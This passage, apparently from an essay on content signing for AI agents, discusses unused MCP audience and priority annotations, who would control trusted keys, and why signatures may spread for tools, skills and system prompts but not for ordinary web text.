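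Optional features also tend to stay unused. MCP already lets servers mark content with its intended audience and priority, but according to the roadmap, most implementers have not adopted these annotations and may not know what they are for. The maintainers are considering dropping them. Signatures are harder to add than a priority mark, and they are useless until somebody checks them.

A dominant firm that chose the trusted keys would also gain power over whose text agents can use. Gmail's rule gives Google less of this power, because a sender can make its own DKIM key without asking Google. Siddique raises a similar concern about commercial authorities that vouch for signed records, and leaves open whether users will want them.

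Signatures could therefore spread within a few years for tools, skills and system prompts, where a provider can require them or one company controls both signing and verification. For ordinary web text, the incentives look more like those for DNSSEC, and no model provider can offer every publisher a discount for signing.
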